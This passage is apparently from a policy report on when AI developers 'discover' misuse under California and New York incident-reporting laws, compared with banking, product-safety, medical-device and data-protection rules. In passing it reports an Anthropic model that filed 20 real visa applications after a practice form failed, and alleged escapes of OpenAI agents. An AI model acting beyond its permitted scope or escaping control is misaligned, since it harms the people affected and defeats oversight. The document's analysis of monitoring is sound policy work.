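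Regulators have not settled this question either. California's OES cannot define "discovering" by regulation, so the answer there will have to come from the legislature or from a judge in a case that the Attorney General chooses to bring. New York's office can write rules on what facts are sufficient, but it is more doubtful that it could also set when a developer must look for them, since the statute refers to learning facts.

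### Five ways of not knowing

In the invented toxin case, an attacker injures sixty people on 1 March and the news breaks the next day. The following table gives a rough idea of how strong the state's case would be if the developer then filed no report and neither the police nor anyone else had yet contacted it.

| What the developer did | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Never built any monitoring | Weak | Weak |
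| Switched off monitoring after an alert | Strong if the alert came after the attack, otherwise uncertain | Strong if staff read an alert that pointed to the attack |
| Generated alerts that nobody read | Arguable once the attack was in the news | Weak, unless somebody decided not to read them |
| Kept no logs for some customers | Very weak | Very weak |
| Employed someone who knew and did not pass it on | Strong | Strong |

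If a developer never built monitoring, the state would have to prove that someone with authority at the company believed it highly probable that its model had been involved in a particular attack, and deliberately avoided finding out. News reports of the attack would rarely be enough on their own, because the attacker might have used another company's model or no model at all. An internal memo rejecting a classifier because it would "create reporting obligations" would prove a motive for avoiding knowledge, but not a belief about any particular attack.

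Section 19 is no better for the state, because a company with no monitoring knows few facts that would prompt it to investigate. That changes when the police call on 5 March with a name. The company then has actual notice, and if it declines to search its account records, its ignorance looks deliberate. If the company is a large developer, the state could also ask whether it broke its framework or misled the public about its safeguards, neither of which depends on the company knowing about an attack.

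**Monitoring switched off after an alert.** Suppose a classifier flags an account on 3 March for questions about the same toxin. A manager reads the alert and orders the team to disable the classifier and leave the account alone. This is close to what happened in *Global-Tech*. The state would have to prove what the manager had read, that he connected it with the attack, and that he wanted to avoid confirmation. The company will offer other reasons for the order, such as too many false alarms, the cost of reviewers or complaints about privacy. Records from before 3 March would help to show the real reason. If the team had been asking for months to replace a faulty classifier, the timing may be a coincidence. If nobody had ever complained about it, a jury or judge will infer that the manager wanted to avoid confirmation.

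If the court treats 3 March as the date of discovery, the California report was due on 18 March. In New York, the state may not need to argue that the developer avoided knowing, because the alert and the news together could already support a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The report would then have been due on 6 March.

The case is weaker if the alert came in February. The manager may have thought it highly probable that a customer was planning something, but no critical safety incident had yet occurred for anyone to discover. The state would have to show that he connected the alert to the news when he read it, and kept the classifier off to avoid confirming the link. Otherwise he was reckless but probably did not breach the reporting rule.

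The company's software detected the attacker in February, but nobody read its alerts. The law attributes to a company the knowledge of its agents, and the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the leading American summary of agency law, does not treat a computer program as an agent. The software's detection alone therefore probably does not count as the company's knowledge. An unread alert is more like an unopened letter. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which California and New York have both adopted, notice to an organisation takes effect when it would have reached the right person if the organisation had exercised due diligence, which means maintaining and following reasonable routines for passing on important information. The code governs commercial transactions, so the state could use this rule only as an analogy.

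The state's argument is stronger after the attack, because staff who know about the company's queue of unread toxin alerts, and who then read about a toxin attack, know enough that a prudent person would search the queue. If a search would have taken a day, section 19 would suggest that the company had notice on 3 March. A New York court would find this harder to accept, because nobody had learned the facts in the alert.

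The state would want to know how many alerts the company received, in what order staff read them, how many had been false and who decided how many reviewers to employ. A backlog at a busy company looks like negligence, but a decision to leave one category of alert unread looks more like wilful blindness. In *BMG v. Cox* (2018), Cox, an internet provider, had arranged to delete millions of copyright complaints from one sender without reading them. The federal appeals court in Virginia ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that it was enough if Cox should have known about its customers' infringement, when the jury needed to find knowledge or wilful blindness. The case concerned Cox's liability for its customers' copying, not when a deadline started, but it shows the importance of whether a company failed to read something or arranged not to.

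Some business customers insist that a developer keep none of their data, often for good reasons such as medical confidentiality. If the attacker was using one of these accounts, the developer has nothing to search. Under section 19 the state must show that an inquiry might have revealed the fact, and here it would have revealed nothing, so the argument fails. SB 53's only retention rule requires developers to keep, for five years, the unredacted versions of documents they publish with redactions.

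To prove wilful blindness, the state would have to show that the company agreed to keep no logs because it wanted to avoid learning about this customer. A standard contract that the company offers to thousands of customers would not show that. The case might be different if an alert had flagged the customer in February and the company had moved him to an account without logs the following week.

Deleting logs that already exist is riskier. Once a company can foresee a lawsuit over the attack, it generally has to preserve the evidence, and a California court may hold wilful suppression of evidence against a party. A developer that let its usual deletion schedule run on after the police called would need a good explanation, even though SB 53 itself did not require it to keep anything.

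Suppose a safety analyst reads the attacker's conversations on 9 March, recognises the attack and tells nobody, perhaps because her manager dislikes bad news. The state would have to prove what she read and understood, and that it was her job to pass such things on, but not that any executive knew. The New York report would be due on 12 March and the California report on 24 March.

The company could argue that a developer "discovers" an incident only as an organisation, through its usual process for classifying incidents. New York's statute weakens that argument. It has a separate trigger for a "determination", the word a legislature uses when it means a decision by the organisation, and California's statute does not mention a determination. Accepting the argument would also let a manager keep the reporting deadline from running by discouraging staff from reporting incidents to their superiors.

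The case becomes harder if the analyst saw the conversations but missed the news, while a colleague in the press office knew about the attack but not the account. The state would then need the collective knowledge theory from *Bank of New England*. That case also involved a failure to file reports, which helps the state, but it dealt with bank employees who each knew part of a routine. A court may be less willing to combine what two people in distant departments happened to know.

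### Where the proof would come from

In all five cases the state needs evidence about what went on inside the company. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the act for having no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. That criticism is about compliance in general, but the problem is worse for avoided knowledge, because the public may eventually learn that an incident occurred but will rarely learn who suspected it and when.

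A company's disclosures may not show outsiders when it learned of an incident. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website, and across May and August 2026 it filed 20 incomplete visa applications. Anthropic itself told the government about them and disclosed them in October. None of this would count as a critical safety incident, but if it had, the reporting deadline would have depended on when someone at Anthropic first understood the records, which the dates of the applications and the disclosure do not reveal.

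Employees are the most likely source of evidence that a developer avoided knowing, since they may be the only people to have seen an order to stop reading alerts. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Newsom's expert panel has recommended extending SB 53's whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. A former employee may be freer to explain why a monitoring system disappeared.

The Attorney General can also demand documents, though this can be slow. His office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the losses of control the company has admitted, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). In New York, the new office may require developers to submit further information after a critical safety incident. It could ask when staff first saw signs of the incident and what they did next, but only once it had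 learned of the incident.

The state's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids most of these difficulties. Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by "knowingly" developing and testing models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). On this theory, OpenAI knew that its models were dangerous and its monitoring inadequate, so the state does not need to show that the company knew of the attack or deliberately avoided knowing.

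This also explains how the state can allege that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Under a rule about discovery, the difference could decide the case, because a company that missed a sign may not have seen it. In a public nuisance claim over OpenAI's practices, the state can plead both. It could also win more than the $1 million maximum for failing to file a report. The Associated Press reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

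## How do reporting laws in other industries deal with firms that do not look?

Lawmakers in other industries have often decided in advance how to treat a company that avoids finding out about problems. American law on child abuse images does not require companies to look for them. Product safety law treats a company as knowing what a careful one would have found out, and banking law requires banks to look and punishes those that do not. EU law on online platforms bars governments from imposing a general duty to look.

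### Reporting with no duty to look

Like SB 53, the American law on child sexual abuse material makes the duty to report depend on what a company knows. It already applies to AI developers. Online companies must report to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) apparent abuse images, attempts to entice children for sex, and child sex trafficking. NCMEC, a non-profit, passes the reports to the police. Under the U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers*, a company must act "as soon as reasonably possible after obtaining actual knowledge" of the facts. If the facts suggest only that a crime involving abuse images is planned or imminent, the company "may" report it.

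Under subsection (f), nothing in the section requires a company to monitor its users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for evidence. One reason for the disclaimer is constitutional, since courts might treat a company that the government forces to search as an arm of the police. A company that never looks and never receives a complaint cannot commit the offence of knowingly failing to report. PolicyRisk, which publishes summaries of federal statutes, puts the maximum fine for that offence at $850,000 for a first offence by a service with at least 100 million monthly users, and $1 million for a repeat.

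According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 2,000 companies had registered to send reports, but just over 300 sent any in 2025, and five of them sent more than 75 per cent of the 21.3 million total. NCMEC also offers companies a list of hashes, digital fingerprints that let software recognise known abuse images, but only 78 companies used it. Some of the companies that sent no reports may have had nothing to report, but no law obliged them to check.

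The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) gives NCMEC's counts for eight companies, which together sent 81 per cent of the reports.

| Company | Reports in 2025 | A problem that NCMEC found |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly 11 million | Poor quality in nearly 1.2 million reports of enticement and trafficking |
| TikTok | Over 3.6 million | Routine reports of content unrelated to child exploitation |
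| Amazon AI Services | Over 1.1 million | No information on location or suspect in any report |
| Snapchat | Over 752,000 | Too little substance in reports about chats |
| Discord | Nearly 490,000 | Missing location or account details |
| xAI | Over 135,000 | More than 90 per cent unusable at first, for lack of user information |
| Grindr | Over 111,000 | Location information in only 4 per cent of reports |
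| Roblox | Over 65,000 | Few reports of groups that coerce children into harming themselves, compared with the number from the public |

### Do the counts follow the effort to detect?

Differences in the number of reports companies file are weak evidence of how hard each one looks. In *West Virginia Attorney General Sues Apple*, the West Virginia Attorney General's Office, the plaintiff, contrasts Apple's 267 reports in 2023 with Google's 1.47 million and Meta's 30.6 million, and blames Apple for not using available detection tools. Apple's failure to scan may well explain much of the gap, but Meta also runs social networks with billions of users, where one viral image can produce thousands of reports.

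Meta began to bundle related reports in March 2024, so its later totals are not comparable with that 30.6 million. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), a study of disclosures by 15 technology firms and two non-profits, found that reports grew over a decade largely because the number of user accounts grew. NCMEC warns in *Data Insights* that its figures do not measure how common the crimes are.

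Changes within the same market are better evidence. In December 2020 an EU privacy rule began to bar online platforms from voluntarily scanning for abuse material. Reports concerning EU countries then fell by about 58 per cent until the EU passed a temporary exemption, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. NCMEC campaigns for scanning and produced the figure itself, but abuse is very unlikely to have more than halved just as the rule took effect. The exemption lapsed in April 2026, and in July the Council of the EU announced its return until April 2028.

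Facebook's encryption of private messages had a similar effect. In *Testimony of Yiota Souras* (2025), NCMEC's chief legal officer told Congress that Facebook had reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents in 2024 than in 2023, even after she adjusted for bundling. She called encryption the most probable cause and said that a company that disables its own ability to detect abuse "chooses to blind itself". Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and Synchronoss also reported at least 20 per cent less that year for reasons she could not explain, so encryption may not account for all of Facebook's decline. Encryption also protects the privacy of everyone else who uses the service, as NCMEC acknowledges, and American law allowed Facebook to adopt it.

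The number of reports an AI developer files can rise for several reasons at once. OpenAI filed 75,027 child exploitation reports in the first half of 2025. The company attributed the sharp rise from the previous year to more capacity for reviewing cases, new ways for users to upload images, and a growing number of users, according to *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*. Of these, only review capacity reflects more effort to detect abuse, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the increase it explains.

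A high count may not mean good detection either. Amazon (2026) told Senator Chuck Grassley that it had scanned public web data before training its models on it, and had reported 1,098,047 possible abuse images in 2025. When people later checked them, 99.6 per cent were false alarms and 4,376 were real. Amazon had deliberately set its software to flag too much rather than miss something. Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that journalists and legislators thought for months that AI had generated the images, because Amazon had ticked a box marked "Generative AI" on NCMEC's form. According to NCMEC, Amazon's reports included neither the files nor their hashes, so NCMEC could not have discovered the error from them.

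Reports of child sex trafficking are evidence against the worry that a duty to report discourages firms from looking, which the economic models predict in some conditions. Congress made these reports compulsory in 2024, but still did not require companies to search. Reports from online companies rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to *Testimony of Staca Shehan* (Shehan, 2026). Either the companies already knew of many cases they had not reported, or the new duty led them to look harder. Poor reports explain part of the rise, given what NCMEC found in Meta's. Still, there is no sign that companies responded by looking less.

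### What would transfer from the child protection law

SB 53 has no equivalent of subsection (f), in which Congress ruled out a duty to search. This omission gives the state a modest argument when it asks a court to read "discovering" broadly. A developer would reply that silence does not create a duty.

Hash matching transfers badly to AI conversations. A hash list works because offenders share the same images repeatedly, and NCMEC's staff check each image at least three times before adding it. No equivalent list exists for conversations about nerve agents, since each attacker asks in different words. A developer therefore has to judge meaning, which produces more errors than matching files.

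Public counts would be even harder to copy. Grassley opened an inquiry into the eight companies in April 2026, and by August NCMEC said that all of them had improved their reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026). Amazon introduced human review before it files a report, and Grindr agreed to resubmit about 54,000 old reports with better location data. Grassley could apply this pressure because NCMEC had given him figures for each named company. The public gets no such figures under SB 53, and with so few reportable events, a company's count would probably be zero whether or not it looked for them.

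NCMEC used a more promising method with Roblox. It compared the company's own reports of one type of abuse with the public's reports of that abuse on the platform, and the gap suggested that Roblox was missing cases. OES also receives reports from the public, so it could notice when outsiders keep reporting incidents at a developer that reports none.

### Treating a firm as if it knew

The US Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report "immediately" once it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect. Under the imputed knowledge rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, the Consumer Product Safety Commission treats a company that ignores warnings as knowing "what it would have known if it had exercised due care" to check complaints.

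The Commission has also set time limits for each step. According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Time computations*, it attributes to a company any information that reaches an employee "capable of appreciating the significance of the information", and ordinarily allows at most five days, excluding weekends and holidays, for it to reach the person responsible for reporting. Risk Management Magazine's *The Importance of Timely Product Safety Reporting* (2026) explains that a company unsure whether something is reportable may investigate, normally for no more than ten business days, and that reporting "immediately" means within 24 hours. After the ten days, the Commission assumes that the company knows everything a diligent investigation would have found.

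In the invented toxin case, the police give the developer the attacker's name on 5 March. Under the same rule, the developer could decline to search its records, but by about 19 March the regulator would treat it as having searched them, and the report would be due a day later. The state would not need to show why the developer had declined, which is the hardest thing to prove under the doctrine of wilful blindness. The rule would be slower, however, because it permits two weeks of investigation, far longer than New York's 72 hours.

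The CPSC wrote these rules as its interpretation of the Act, so a court could disagree with them. The Act itself supports them on penalties, though. It penalizes only "knowing" violations, but defines knowledge to include what was "obtainable upon the exercise of due care". SB 53 has no such definition.

American health privacy law applies the same idea to "discovery", the word California used in SB 53. Hospitals and insurers must notify patients of a data breach within 60 days of discovering it. The regulations treat a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known of it "by exercising reasonable diligence". In a dispute about SB 53, the state could cite this definition to argue that "discovery" can sensibly include what a diligent company would have found. The developer could answer that federal lawmakers had to add the diligence wording to get that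 result.

### When does a device maker become aware?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives medical device manufacturers 30 days to report after they "become aware" that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Under Part 803 of its regulations, a manufacturer becomes aware when "any of your employees" has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred. If an event requires urgent action to protect the public, the limit is five working days, and that period can start when a manager or a member of the reporting staff recognises the danger "from any information, including any trend analysis".

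This would cover the safety analyst who recognises the attack and tells nobody, because her knowledge alone would start the reporting period. It would also prevent a company from arguing that it discovers incidents only through a formal process. It would not cover an unread alert, since no employee would be aware of the incident. The reference to trend analysis applies only if somebody has done the analysis and seen the result.

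The FDA requires two things that SB 53 does not. Device manufacturers must investigate each event they report and include information they could obtain by contacting the hospital or testing the device, as well as what they already have. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Under a similar rule, an AI developer would have to report a foiled poisoning plot in which its safeguards had failed.

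Device makers rarely see their products in use, so the FDA also relies on hospitals. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. Congress imposed this duty in 1990 after a 1986 study by its auditors found that less than one per cent of device problems in hospitals reached the FDA. A company that builds a medical or legal service on someone else's model is somewhat like a hospital, because it sees harm that the developer may not. The comparison fails for deliberate misuse, since a customer who uses the model to commit a crime will not report it.

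The FDA can also order makers of certain high-risk devices to monitor them after sale, under a plan that the agency approves. It chooses the devices for which missing information would matter most, rather than requiring the same monitoring of every manufacturer. Being selective would save little in frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers. The power to approve the plan would be new, however, because neither OES nor New York's office can approve or reject a developer's monitoring.

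### Making the search compulsory: banks

Banks have a duty to look for suspicious activity as well as a duty to report it, and the threshold for reporting is low. Under the regulations of the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, part of the US Treasury, a bank must file a suspicious activity report on any completed or attempted transaction of $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that the money comes from crime or that the transaction has no lawful purpose. The bank ordinarily has 30 days to file after it first detects the facts.

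"Reason to suspect" covers a bank that had the facts but failed to draw the conclusion. So that banks get the facts, the law also requires them to run an anti-money-laundering programme with internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. A 2016 rule spelled out that the programme must include "ongoing monitoring to identify and report suspicious transactions".

The TD Bank case shows what a duty to monitor adds to a duty to report. In October 2024 the bank pleaded guilty to failures in its anti-money-laundering programme and agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion. Prosecutors found that from 2018 to 2024 it had left 92 per cent of its transaction volume, worth about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring. Money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars through its accounts. TD could not argue in its defence that it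 had never noticed most of the suspicious payments, because failing to monitor them was itself an offence.

U.S. Bank, which settled in 2018, is even closer to the invented developer with a queue of unread alerts. It had capped the number of alerts its software produced according to how many staff it had to review them. When staff sampled transactions just below the cut-off, they found that 30 to 80 per cent of the sample deserved a report. The bank stopped the sampling instead of raising the cap. It agreed to pay $613 million over these and other failures. Under SB 53, a developer that did the same with its classifiers would have broken the law only if it had promised otherwise in its framework.

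### What compulsory monitoring costs

Banks have a strong reason to report too much. A bank that fails to report a payment that turns out to be criminal can face an enormous fine, while an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. Takáts (2011), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, models how rising fines for missed reports lead banks to report transactions they barely suspect, until the reports no longer help investigators tell which cases matter. He proposes lowering the fines and charging banks a small fee for each report.

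The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017 they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, about 4 per cent of reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement, which works out to roughly one alert in 600. The banks had an interest in making the system look wasteful, and an investigator can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it.

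*Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, is more favourable. It surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72 per cent had used these and other bank reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. Compliance cost the 11 banks it examined between 0.4 and 2.4 per cent of their operating expenses, and the burden was heavier for the smaller ones. Compulsory monitoring was affordable for these banks, and investigators used the reports, even if many led nowhere.

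False alarms are a bigger problem for an AI developer because catastrophic misuse is rare. If a service has 100 million conversations a week and five come from people seriously planning an attack, a classifier that catches all five but wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000 will produce about 100,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. If a second, slower classifier wrongly passed on only one in 100 of those, reviewers would have about 1,000 false alarms a week, which a handful of people could check. But if the law punished missed reports severely and required reports of mere suspicion, a nervous developer might send the state all 100,000. Amazon did something similar with its training data without any such threat. Meta (2026) told Grassley that companies can already send reports of child exploitation faster than the police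 can act on them.

Under SB 53's narrow definition of an incident, extending the reporting duty to suspicions would risk over-reporting, but requiring developers to monitor would not. A legislature could adopt banking law's compulsory monitoring programme without its low reporting threshold.

Two other features of banking would be hard to reproduce. Banks must verify who their customers are, so their reports usually include a name, whereas many AI services require little more than an email address. Federal supervisors have also examined banks regularly for decades, so they can compare a bank with many others when they judge whether it has monitored enough. OES has no examiners and only a few companies to compare.

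Banks have also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms because checking them costs more than their business is worth. A developer under similar pressure might refuse service to researchers who study pathogens, because their questions look the most like an attacker's. The law would then hinder some of the people whose work makes an attack easier to stop.

### Awareness and security in data protection law

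The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separates the two duties more cleanly. Article 33 requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach within 72 hours, where feasible, "after having become aware of it". Under guidance from European regulators, a company becomes aware once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a breach has occurred, and it may first make a short investigation. Article 32 separately requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to keep the data secure. According to the regulation's preamble, these measures should enable the company to establish immediately whether a breach has taken place.

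The British regulator's case against Marriott shows how a duty to monitor can apply when a duty to report does not. Hackers entered the systems of the Starwood hotel chain in 2014, and Marriott bought the chain in 2016. Nobody noticed the intruders until September 2018, by which time they had reached about 339 million guest records. The 72-hour deadline for reporting the breach could not start until Marriott knew about it. In 2020 the regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million for poor security, including insufficient monitoring of its databases and of accounts with special access. The fine covered only the months after the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

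California already uses the same structure for personal information. Companies must tell residents about a breach after its "discovery", and another section of the Civil Code requires them to maintain "reasonable security procedures and practices". The reporting duty in SB 53 also begins at discovery, but the law has no matching general duty, and the framework is its nearest substitute.

A security duty applies easily to the theft of model weights, which is a breach like any other, but less well to misuse. Monitoring for hackers rarely intrudes on legitimate users, because hackers have no right to be in the database. But a customer who misuses a model has usually signed up and paid like everyone else, and the developer can find them only by examining what customers write. "Appropriate" measures also have a settled meaning in computer security, because companies, insurers and regulators have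 spent years agreeing on practices such as logging access. There is no comparable agreement on how much of its traffic an AI developer should review, so early cases would depend largely on expert witnesses.

### The EU's ban on general monitoring

To protect privacy and free expression, Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing on providers of intermediary services a general obligation to monitor the information they carry or store, or "actively to seek facts or circumstances indicating illegal activity". Intermediary services include internet access, web hosting and social networks. The EU's Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this rule in *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012). A Belgian music rights society wanted a social network to filter everything its users stored, indefinitely and at the network's expense. The court refused because the filter would have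 burdened the company's freedom to do business, examined users' personal data and risked blocking lawful material.

The ban still allows a court to order a platform to look for something specific. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2019, when it let an Austrian court order Facebook to remove posts equivalent to one already found defamatory. Article 7 allows companies to search voluntarily without losing their protection from liability for what users post. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services under Articles 34 and 35, but they can do much of that by studying samples and patterns, without screening every post for crimes.

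It is uncertain whether Article 8 of the Digital Services Act protects AI developers. Hosting, the most relevant of the protected services, means storing information that a user provides. A chatbot's answers come from the developer's model, so a developer would struggle to call them hosted material. The developer has a better argument for files and past conversations that it stores at a user's request. The AI Act does not affect the Digital Services Act's rules on intermediaries' liability, including Article 8, so if a court classified part of a chatbot as hosting, the Commission could not read the AI Act or its code as requiring a search of everything stored there. The Commission could probably still require classifiers that look for a defined danger, such as help with nerve agents. A developer would object that a classifier has to scan every conversation to find the few that matter, and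 a similar objection succeeded in *Netlog*.

Several arguments for Article 8 apply to AI whether or not the article itself covers AI. People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, and they may stop if they expect a reviewer to read the conversation. Other arguments apply less strongly. Article 8 protects messages between people, and the companies that carry them do little to create them. An AI developer's own model writes one side of every conversation, and the developer already decides which requests the model will refuse.

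The Digital Services Act also shows that a legislature can reject general monitoring and still demand more than SB 53 does once a company learns of a possible threat. Under Article 18, a hosting service that becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety must promptly tell the police. The duty covers crimes that are "likely to take place", so it can apply before anyone is hurt. If the user in the Tumbler Ridge case had lived in the EU, and ChatGPT had counted as a hosting service, OpenAI would have had to tell the police in June 2025 if the flagged conversations gave it grounds to suspect such a crime. That is a lower standard than the credible and imminent plan OpenAI was looking for.

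## Should the law require monitoring, and how could the duty be written?

Neither California nor New York can penalise a frontier developer simply for failing to look for misuse, unless it promised to look. A legislature could change that by requiring developers to monitor the use of their models. The objections concern privacy, the constitutional limits on searches, customers and models that developers cannot observe, and cost. These objections are strong against a duty to look for every kind of misuse, but much weaker against a duty to look for a few catastrophic dangers, such as help with biological weapons, in the use of models that a developer runs on its own servers.

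### Privacy

Developers already scan conversations, but a customer who objects can look for a company that promises not to, and a company that thinks it has been prying too much can cut back. A legal duty to monitor would remove both options for the dangers the law lists.

That list could also grow. Once every large developer has to run classifiers for nerve agents, a later legislature could add drug dealing, or abortion in a state that bans it, with little extra burden on anyone but the users. No statute can prevent this, but legislators can make it harder by naming the dangers in the text, so that adding one requires a legislative vote rather than just an agency decision.

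How much privacy users lose depends on the monitoring method. In December 2024 Anthropic described a system called Clio, in which a model summarises conversations without personal details, groups the summaries by subject and discards any group with too few accounts. Staff see descriptions of the groups, not individual conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. But a system that discards small groups to protect privacy would also discard the conversations of five people working on a nerve agent.

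Any method with a strict privacy guarantee has the same problem. Under differential privacy, a mathematical standard for such guarantees, adding or removing one person's data may change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. Here e is about 2.718, and ε is a small number that the company chooses. For an alarm, this means:

P(alarm | one attacker) ≤ e^ε × P(alarm | no attacker)

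Suppose that ε is 1 and the alarm goes off by mistake 0.1 per cent of the time. With one attacker, it can go off at most 0.27 per cent of the time, so it will miss a lone attacker at least 99.7 per cent of the time, however good the software is. With five attackers, the false alarm rate is multiplied by e^5, or about 148, so the alarm can go off up to 15 per cent of the time. With seven or more, the formula sets no limit. A company could therefore give its users this guarantee and still study fraud rings, influence operations and common ways of getting round a model's refusals, but it could not search for a lone poisoner.

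Software has to examine every conversation to find one person, but a human does not have to read them all. With the two-stage screening described in the section on other industries, reviewers would read about 1,000 harmless conversations a week out of 100 million. That is a small intrusion overall, but reviewers would repeatedly read the conversations of the same people, such as microbiologists, emergency planners and thriller writers. A developer could spare some of them by letting them prove who they are, though they would then give up another kind of privacy.

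### Searches that the state compels

The Fourth Amendment bars unreasonable searches by the government, not by private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal agents did not need a warrant to repeat a search that FedEx employees had already made of a damaged parcel. A developer that chooses to read a customer's conversations and then tells the police is in much the same position as those employees.

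*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows a limit to this freedom. AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to a customer's email as known child abuse material, and AOL sent the email to NCMEC, where an analyst opened it and all four attachments. The federal appeals court in Denver held that NCMEC was a government body or acted as one, and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. Ackerman still lost, because the courts found that the analyst had acted in good faith.

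The federal appeals court for California went further in *United States v. Wilson* (2021). Google's software had matched four images to known ones, but no Google employee had opened them before a police officer did. The court held that the officer needed a warrant. The federal appeals court for New York agreed in *United States v. Maher* (2024), though it upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith. Federal appeals courts in Cincinnati and New Orleans have taken the opposite view, as did a California state court in a separate prosecution of Wilson.

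These rulings matter for AI because a classifier's flag on a conversation is much less certain than an image match. If a developer sent flagged conversations to the police without any of its staff reading them, a court in California or New York would probably require officers to get a warrant before reading them. Human review before a report therefore protects a later prosecution as well as reducing false alarms.

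In all these cases the companies had searched by choice. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the federal appeals court that covers California held that Yahoo and Facebook were not acting for the government, partly because federal law required them to report abuse material but not to search for it. A duty to monitor would remove that reason. The nearest Supreme Court precedent is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), which concerned federal rules on drug and alcohol tests for train crews. The rules required railways to test after serious accidents and permitted them to test in some other cases. The Court treated both kinds of test as government searches. It included the optional tests because the government had removed legal obstacles to them and wanted to share the results. Strong official encouragement to monitor, like a legal duty, might therefore make a company's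 monitoring a government search.

A government search can still be lawful. The Court upheld the railway tests without requiring warrants because their purpose was safety. It ruled the other way in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), where staff at a public hospital tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police. A monitoring law would be more like the railway rules if developers used what they found to close accounts and fix safeguards, and more like the hospital's policy if it mainly supplied prosecutors with names.

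A court might also decide that customers have no constitutional protection for what they type into a chatbot. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Miller* (1976) that bank customers have no such protection for records their bank holds, which helps to explain why banks can be made to monitor payments. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it declined to extend that reasoning to records of a phone's location, and the federal appeals court in Cincinnati has protected the contents of emails since 2010. A chatbot company is a party to the conversation, as a bank is to a payment, but the contents can be as private as a letter.

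Even if a monitoring law failed this test, the usual remedy, excluding evidence from the attacker's trial, would not apply at first. In *Illinois v. Krull* (1987), the Supreme Court admitted evidence that police had gathered in reasonable reliance on a statute that a court later struck down. Later prosecutions would be at risk, as would the law itself if users or developers sued to stop it.

A legislature could lower these risks by requiring developers to report facts about an incident to the state without including the customer's words. Police would need a warrant for the rest unless lives were in immediate danger. This would also avoid a possible conflict with the federal Stored Communications Act, which limits when email and storage companies may give the contents of messages to the government. It is unsettled whether that act covers chatbots.

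### Customers and models that the developer cannot see

A classifier can screen requests even from customers whose data the developer does not keep, because it examines each request while the model is answering and does not need a stored copy. In 2025 OpenAI told software developers that it scanned images for child abuse material even from customers with a zero-retention agreement, and kept any flagged images so that a person could check them. A law could require similar scanning and retention for weapons-related content. This would keep nearly all conversations confidential, but after an attack the developer could not search earlier unflagged conversations for warning signs.

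Attackers who spread their questions over weeks are harder to catch this way. A developer could notice that an account's requests were becoming more dangerous by keeping only a running score for each account, without storing any text. The score would mean little where one account serves thousands of people, as when a company builds a chatbot on someone else's model. Only that company can tell its users apart, so the law would have to make it monitor them or let the developer require this by contract.

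Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a more serious gap. The developer can't see what people do with them on their own machines. The state's November report on AI safety acknowledges that it is difficult to disable models already running on outside servers, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. But many people use these models through cloud companies, and a legislature could put the duty on whichever company runs the model for customers. When people run the models themselves, the remaining protections are pre-release tests of what the model could do if misused, and tips from outsiders.

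A company whose income depends on selling access seems unlikely to publish its model's weights just because downloaded copies are exempt from monitoring. The invented developer in the section on incentives spent $2 million a year on monitoring, and giving the model away would cost it far more.

### Cost, false alarms and floods of reports

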